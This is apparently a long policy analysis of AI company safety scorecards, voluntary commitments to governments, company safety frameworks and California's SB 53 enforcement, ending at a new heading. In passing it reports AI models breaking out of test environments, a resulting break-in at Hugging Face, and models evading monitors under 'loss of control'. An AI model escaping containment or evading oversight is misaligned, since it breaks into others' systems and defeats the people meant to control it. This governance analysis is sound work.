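The index's indicators include whether a company answered that survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics. The effect on its overall grade is probably small, because these are two of ten indicators in a single domain.

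Low scorers have said little in public about their grades. When Reuters asked xAI about the December 2025 round, the company sent what seemed to be an automated reply: "Legacy media lies." Google DeepMind, which got a middling grade, told Reuters that it would keep working on safety as its models became more capable. Neither company disputed a particular finding in its reply. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst possible grades in that round for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. All three got an F in the same domain in July 2026.

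### A discontinued scorecard and a campaign's report card

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) created AI Lab Watch and ran it alone. He listed actions that AI companies could take to avert a catastrophe and scored seven companies on each group of actions. In July 2025 Anthropic had the highest score for sharing information about risks, at 35%, while Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek had zero. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site that September, and wrote that he might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason in his notice, so it is not evidence that he thought scoring had failed. The Future of Life Institute used his list of companies' safety research in its own index, but had to add later papers itself because the site was no longer maintained.

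Campaigners also use grades to argue a case. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in 2026, grades OpenAI against an agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it restructured its business. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had won concessions to ensure that safety would be prioritised. The campaigners write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its charitable mission ahead of profit, so their grades are best read as advocacy.

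Their account of OpenAI's safety teams is slanted. They claim in a heading that OpenAI has dismantled safety teams since it removed safety from its mission statement. Below it, they count four teams over roughly two years, but OpenAI disbanded two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the agreement existed.

The campaigners have a stronger case about the board. The agreement gave OpenAI's nonprofit parent a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, which left two such directors out of 11. The campaigners call this the bare minimum, though one could equally say that OpenAI met its obligation early. The promise to prioritise safety had no similarly specific requirement or deadline, so both sides can still argue about whether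 OpenAI has kept it.

### Whether scores change conduct

Scorecards have changed what some companies publish. In the 2024 transparency round, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues also credit their index with new disclosures about how companies protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 round described these protections, whereas researchers scoring the White House commitments had found nothing public from 11 of 16 companies.

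The effect of a scorecard seems to depend on who reads it. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model, so they have a reason to ask how it was made, and they can buy from a competitor. Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, more than double the average for companies that also sell to consumers. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy enough for business use. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39, and IBM had less to hide than most. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, a small sum in this industry.

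Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a company has little reason to keep improving once it is clear of the bottom. xAI scored 14 points, which suggests that some companies are not worried even by last place.

Companies also tend to earn the easy points. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to their models, which their customers and lawyers would want anyway. Nine named their supplier of computing power. The average score was only 15% on the properties of training data, where openness could help a copyright plaintiff. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, although a large overlap would invalidate those results. Each indicator is worth one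 point however difficult or risky the disclosure is, so a company can reach a respectable total before it answers the most revealing questions.

A company can raise its transparency score without acting more safely. It earns the point for publishing a risk evaluation even if the results are alarming, and on some indicators it can earn one by explaining that another firm holds the information. IBM's answers closely followed the format of the researchers' examples, which made the answers easier to compare and also shows how directly a company can prepare for the test.

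The AI Safety Index is meant to grade what companies do, but most of its evidence is documents too. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

Companies' conduct on whistleblowing can differ greatly from their written policies. Reviewers praised several companies' policies for offering anonymous channels and some protection from retaliation, but found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Meta's grade was still the only one to rise in July 2026, partly because of a more detailed safety framework, even though the same report found that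 it had weakened its pledge to pause.

OpenAI led the July 2026 index on risk assessment. Two months later, the Midas Project accused it of releasing models without risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had also told the institute that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. An overall grade can hide a gap like that, even though the risk to the company's own systems begins when its staff start using the model.

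Where companies' safety practices have improved, the grades are only one possible cause. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Companies also respond to lawsuits, customers and their own accidents. The institute's index grades nearly every leading developer, so there is no similar group of ungraded companies to compare them with.

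The organisers could create a better comparison by choosing some indicators at random to keep secret, collecting evidence on them, and publishing it a year later. If companies improved on the published indicators but not on the secret ones, they would be working to raise their scores. Testing the products themselves would also help. Microsoft had to change its software, not just publish a policy, to reduce its errors on darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5%, though the change may have worked best on photographs like those in the test.

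## Voluntary AI commitments made to governments, 2023 to 2026

A company that gets a low grade on someone else's scorecard can reply that it never accepted the standard. It cannot say this once it has promised a government that it will meet the standard. Breaking that promise should therefore hurt the company more than a low grade would, provided outsiders can tell that the company broke it.

### What the companies promised

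In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in a three-page document. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

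The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a literal reading, a company whose models stayed just behind GPT-4 had promised nothing about them. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, so that the commitments would cover its next, stronger model.

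At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments; the newcomers included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

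Like the White House, the summit's hosts, South Korea and Britain, set up no body to monitor compliance.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined whether the 16 White House signatories had kept their word. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an extract from the original wording. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

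The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met four and scored 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
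| Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them, with outside experts as well as staff | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights. A table in another version of the study gives Palantir full marks on this commitment, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

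One of the three indicators on weights concerns insider threats. The White House text called for a "robust insider threat detection program", a system for catching employees who might steal or leak the weights. The researchers read each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for anything else the company had done since the start of 2023 that fitted the wording. Adobe and Amazon both scored zero, because the researchers found nothing for Adobe and nothing specific to Amazon's main model, Nova. Anthropic scored one because it had mentioned an insider-risk programme in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

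The indicator shows only that Anthropic had told the public about its programme and Amazon had not. The point Anthropic scored does not show that its programme works or is better than Amazon's. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, and it would be surprising if it made no effort to catch dishonest staff.

### Why silence counted as failure

The researchers thought it fair to judge the companies on public evidence because the promises were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This method also gave each company control over its own score. But only the commitment on public reporting, which accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven commitments in full, published nothing about them, and scored close to zero on all seven.

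The 52% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of promises the companies kept, because their silence lowers it and other scoring choices raise it. The researchers took companies' statements at face value and gave full marks on labelling to companies that make no audio or images. Anthropic got four of its 24 points that way. Without those indicators, it would have met 20 of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. Every company also received a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body.

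The researchers also credited a company for a helpful step even when it did something else that worked against that step. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though its end-to-end encryption stops anyone from spotting the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms.

Some silence is defensible, since details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

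Counting silence as failure is still a sensible rule for a scorecard, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad score by publishing nothing. But the rule weakens the accusation, since a company that scores zero can reply that it does the work but does not discuss it, and no outsider can prove otherwise.

The scores also cannot show whether signing changed the companies' behavior, because nobody scored them before they signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. The researchers suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they also do to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test their models.

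### How vague wording protects a signatory

The two scorers agreed on only 76% of their judgements before discussing their differences. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers say the ambiguous wording of the commitments was a main reason for the disagreements. A journalist or customer has little chance of deciding whether a company kept a promise if people who had studied the text closely often could not agree.

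The commitment on risks to society is the vaguest. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and to "protecting children", without specifying how much they will do. The promise to test models by attacking them has the same fault, since a company could claim to have kept it after one afternoon of testing.

Companies read such wording in their own favour. Meta claimed that its public material on its models' abilities and limits met the commitment to share information. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders who report security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims. Their reading of the commitments is the more natural one, but neither company had agreed to accept it.

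In the inequality from the opening section, p is the chance that misconduct comes to light. A broken promise comes to light only if outsiders learn the facts and recognise them as a breach. If nobody can say what the promise required, p is close to zero even when all the facts are public, and the company still gets good publicity when it signs. Vagueness is most useful to companies that care about their reputations, since a shameless one could break a precise promise and carry on.

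*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. Companies could also publish a report six months after signing. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them. Readers can dispute the entries, but they can see what the company believes it has committed to.

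### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments included one term that anyone could check, a deadline for companies to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in roughly the last week. xAI produced only a draft, and Mistral and Zhipu AI missed the deadline.

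The late rush suggests the deadline had some effect, since three large companies are unlikely to have finished in the same week by chance. The deadline also made it easy to point out when a company missed it. But the commitments set no consequence for missing it, and a weak document would meet it as well as a strong one.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of promises, were not among the signatories. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into outside computer systems during tests. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it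 takes up two pages, one of them for signatures, and provides that each company should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially where it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. They should also stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
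3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These terms are more concrete than most of the 2023 commitments. A journalist can ask a company who its auditor is and which directors sit on the committee, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed.

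The auditor reports its findings to the board, and the accord does not require the company to publish them. The public could learn that a company had hired an auditor without learning that the auditor was alarmed. The accord also names no enforcer and sets no penalty.

News reports differ on how firm the wording is. The news agency ANI, in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers, whereas Mascellino uses "should" and notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a company that ignored the layers would be breaking a promise, even though "should" on its own would make them only a recommendation.

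Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A promise that binds only morally depends on the signatory's conscience or on others' willingness to punish a breach. The federal government has more leverage over these six companies than almost anyone else, because it can regulate them and buy from them. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, which gave the companies little reason to expect the government to use that leverage.

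People on the signatories' side disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The administration has a separate voluntary arrangement for reviewing new models before release, but outsiders cannot read its terms. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to reveal them only to selected companies that might take part. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Secrecy protects participants even better than vagueness does, because critics cannot accuse a company of breaking terms they have not seen.

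### The objection to Mark Warner's bill

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

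One objection doesn't show how many senators would have supported the bill in an ordinary vote. There is also no good evidence that the accord defeated the bill. Early that morning, Everett and Gold (2026) had already reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations over a bipartisan bill were stuck. The accord may matter more in later debates, because opponents of a new law can now argue that the companies have already agreed to do what it would require.

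### The case for voluntary commitments

Governments can obtain promises much faster than they can pass laws. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and its drafters had to revise it during that time to cover models like GPT-4. Voluntary commitments also let companies try different safety methods while nobody knows which work best, and one set can apply in several countries.

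A promise can also establish a norm. After July 2023, a critic who complained that a company did not let outsiders test its models could quote the company's own commitment rather than just state a preference. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all promised outside testing in 2023, and the researchers found public evidence that all five had done some. They might have done it anyway, but a company that stopped would have had a broken promise to explain.

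Supporters can also argue that voluntary commitments make it easier to legislate later. The 2023 signatories expected regulation to replace their promises, and the signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that already follow a rule have less reason to fight it, and legislators can see how it works before they impose it on everyone.

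This argument is convincing only if the promise is precise enough to enforce and a legislature then acts. A court could hardly enforce a duty to commit "generally" to protecting children. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was easier to turn into law, which California did in September 2025, 16 months after the summit.

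## Company safety frameworks, before and after California's SB 53

The safety frameworks that companies agreed at Seoul to publish are their most detailed public promises about severe dangers from AI. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, OpenAI's from December 2023 and Google DeepMind's from May 2024. A typical framework has four parts, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). The company names dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It tests new models for them and lists the safeguards it must have in place before releasing a model with those abilities. It promises to hold the model back if the safeguards are not good enough.

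Frameworks have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed one of its framework's thresholds, so it switched on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. These include software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic could still release the model with those safeguards in place, and it is much harder for a company to keep a promise to hold back a model it wants to sell.

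The company that makes this promise also runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that elects most of the directors. Anthropic's main duty to outsiders is to publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026.

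Some revisions correct mistakes, but outsiders can struggle to tell a correction from a retreat. In the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered model theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic explained that few employees were capable of this, and that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy. This explanation is reasonable, but a company about to miss its own standard could have given the same one.

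### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause until its safeguards were adequate. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

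Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave unclear results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

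Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards it would need later. It cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was giving up the pledge because it expected this to happen, before it had faced that choice with any model.

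Anthropic's new policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
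| All competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

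Anthropic's list covers only the first three rows. The fourth row follows from what the list leaves out, and it describes the situation that Anthropic said was likely enough to justify rewriting the policy. Anthropic's promises to delay therefore apply when it would lose relatively little ground by delaying.

Anthropic replaced its old promise to stop with promises to disclose more. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will also publish a plan with safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and publicly grade itself against them. Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic hopes that publicising the gap between its own safeguards and what the industry needs will help to change government policy, so the disclosures are meant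 to put pressure on governments as well as on Anthropic itself.

OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat ten months earlier. In April 2025 it added a clause to its voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that permits but does not oblige it to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one reckless release would let all the others loosen their requirements.

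Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024, when they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Anthropic's account is consistent with that prediction, although Anthropic attributes the pressure to rivals and slow governments and does not mention investors.

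### Candid, shameless or both

Anthropic does not fit the definition of a shameless actor here, because it had not continued a breach after someone exposed it. It announced the change before reaching the danger levels in question, and gave reasons that people could dispute. It also described how it could have avoided the embarrassment by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that wanted only to protect its image would probably have chosen the loose definitions.

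The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments by changing the policy, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

The disagreement is partly about what Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, an Anthropic insider argues that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer also admits that it was "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself.

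People may have acted on that impression, for example by taking a job at Anthropic because of the pledge or deciding that a law was less urgent. Anyone who did has a fair complaint, even if the pledge's terms allowed the revision, because Anthropic kept whatever trust and staff the pledge had won it. A company can therefore be candid about its present plans and still treat unfairly the people who relied on its old ones.

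Anthropic's argument that a unilateral pause would do no good also suits its commercial interests. That does not make the argument wrong, and Anthropic's remaining promises offer a way to test how sincerely it holds that view. Anthropic has said it will wait if it ever has both a clear lead and a dangerous model, and keeping that promise would cost it money.

For now, critics have little to expose, because a model that would have violated the old version might comply with the new one. Withdrawing the pledge did some damage to Anthropic's reputation once, but breaking it could have done damage with every release.

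Critics also disagree about what the standard should be. Restoring the pledge to pause would not satisfy Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also thinks the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's chatbots.

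### The July 2026 review

The Future of Life Institute examined the retreat across the industry in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. Using evidence up to 3 June, its experts graded the frameworks on how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and on who inside the company is responsible.

The experts said that the weakened pledges to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, some of which now depend on what competitors do, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse its change. In doing so, it assumed that a pause by one company would do good, which Anthropic disputes.

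Experts found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They found it unclear which internal body, if any, could stop a release at Google DeepMind without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its framework would not stop the release of a model that failed its tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile endorsed the option of a pause, within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one too. But they would stop only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. Their proposals also leave open what would trigger a pause and who would decide. A company can keep such a promise for years without doing anything, which gives a watchdog even less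 to criticize than a withdrawn pledge does.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic's critics addressed a different audience in November 2026, shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. Its signatories say that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

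The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement, although it says only that it "joined" the signatories in its release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development online as Beff Jezos.

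That range makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint. It also means the signatories probably want incompatible things from Anthropic, since some would like it to slow down and others object mainly to its support for regulation. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. In *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, Frank (2026) counted about 430 signatures by the evening after the statement's publication, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 1,000 by 24 November.

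The signatories' charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is inaccurate, because Anthropic announced the February change on its website, explained it at length and published the full new text. Their charge that it benefits from a reputation for safety is fairer. Anthropic's answer on the pledges is still the one it gave in February, that a company pausing alone could leave the field to less careful rivals.

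Anthropic has shown no public sign so far of changing its policy because of the statement. Its critics chose a moment when investors had leverage, because people deciding whether to buy shares can refuse or offer less. But some investors may worry that a damaged reputation will drive away customers, while others may be relieved that Anthropic no longer promises to stop work. The statement also makes no specific demand, so even a worried company would have to guess what would satisfy its critics.

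### What SB 53 changed

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to TensorFeed, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about compliance. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

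SB 53 attaches a penalty to company safety frameworks, which previously had none, but lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project.

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their legal duties and their voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in a compliance framework. OpenAI published its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A critic now has to check which document contains a promise before asking whether breaking it was illegal.

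OpenAI had already shown in February how much room a company has to interpret its own rules. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards, in the dispute over ambiguous wording described in the opening section. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when a high risk of cyberattack occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI both clarified the rule and applied it in the safety report it published with the model.

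### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second accusation, in September 2026, is easier to check. OpenAI's May framework covers four categories of risk and describes risk tiers from 1, the least serious, to 3. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that none of the safety reports for these models assigned a tier in any category.

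OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyberattacks. The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the May document explained how its practices fit legal requirements.

The text of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports each side on different points.

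| Risk | What OpenAI wrote in May | What it published with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | No tier, but a rating for Astra under the Preparedness Framework |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers | No tier |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers, because its approach was still "exploratory" | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, most of them subject to change | No tier and, according to the Midas Project, no equivalent rating |

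OpenAI had no tiers to assign for manipulation, so the accusation that it left out four tiers is too broad. For the other risks, it wrote that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also wrote that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable and publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. OpenAI could argue that it had assigned the tiers internally and that publishing details does not mean publishing every tier.

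That defence is weakest for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. The Preparedness Framework has no category for this risk, so OpenAI could not offer a rating from it instead. If OpenAI published no assessment of the risk anywhere, it is hard to see which details it had published. The omission also matters more than a missing label because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

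A regulator could settle the question by asking OpenAI for its internal assessments. If they contain tiers, the dispute is about whether OpenAI should have published them. If they don't, OpenAI may have failed to follow its own procedure.

### What a $1 million penalty can deter

If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it instead counted each release's four missing tiers as separate violations, the maximum would be $12 million. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year, which is probably low for OpenAI, takes in $3 million in under three hours and $12 million in about ten and a half.

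A penalty that small can still be enough to enforce duties that cost little to meet. Publishing a tier that staff have already worked out costs almost nothing, and few companies would risk a court case to avoid it. But delaying a flagship model for a month could cost far more than any penalty in these examples. SB 53 is therefore better suited to making companies publish what they know than to making them delay a model.

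Publishing bad news can also hurt a company. In OpenAI's framework, a model in the top tier for loss of control can evade human control without monitors reliably detecting it. A company that had to publish that about its own model on the day of release might prefer to pay the fine, unless customers or regulators would punish it for keeping quiet.

In August, before the Midas Project's accusation, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that followed the models' escape. At the end of September, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had ordered OpenAI to hand over information and was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

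California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The introduction focuses on the break-ins and OpenAI's safety assurances and does not mention the missing tiers. The state seeks civil penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its conduct, which could matter far more to the company than $1 million.

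### How a safety promise becomes evidence

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the principle, older than SB 53, that a business may not mislead the people it deals with. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

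The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, may use the same approach. On 30 September 2026, a day after the White House accord, it confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation had begun in the summer, so the accord cannot have prompted it. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how federal law could apply.

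A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Suppose a company tells business customers that its AI agents run in isolated environments. Investigators could demand its test records and internal messages to see what it knew at the time. If those records showed agents repeatedly reaching the internet, the company would be in legal trouble whether or not it felt embarrassed.

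A vague promise such as "we take safety seriously" is less useful as evidence than words like "isolated" and "monitored", which describe facts and are easier to disprove. A company could also argue that a claim was irrelevant to its customers, since a threshold for biological weapons in a long policy document may not have influenced someone who bought a chatbot subscription.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if nobody made a false claim. To do so, it must show that the practice caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. General fear of advanced AI would not meet that test. The FTC has not said whether it is pursuing deception, unfairness or both, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The New York Post reported that the FTC was preparing formal demands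 for documents and testimony. The agency also plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Consumer law also limits what a company gains by withdrawing a promise. Anthropic's customers can no longer rely on its pledge to pause, so the pledge is little help to a court in deciding what the company owes them now. But it is still a record of what Anthropic told people between 2023 and 2026. If a company never intended to keep such a pledge, making it was dishonest even if the company later withdrew it. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that this was true of its own pledge.

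### Whether penalties teach companies to promise less

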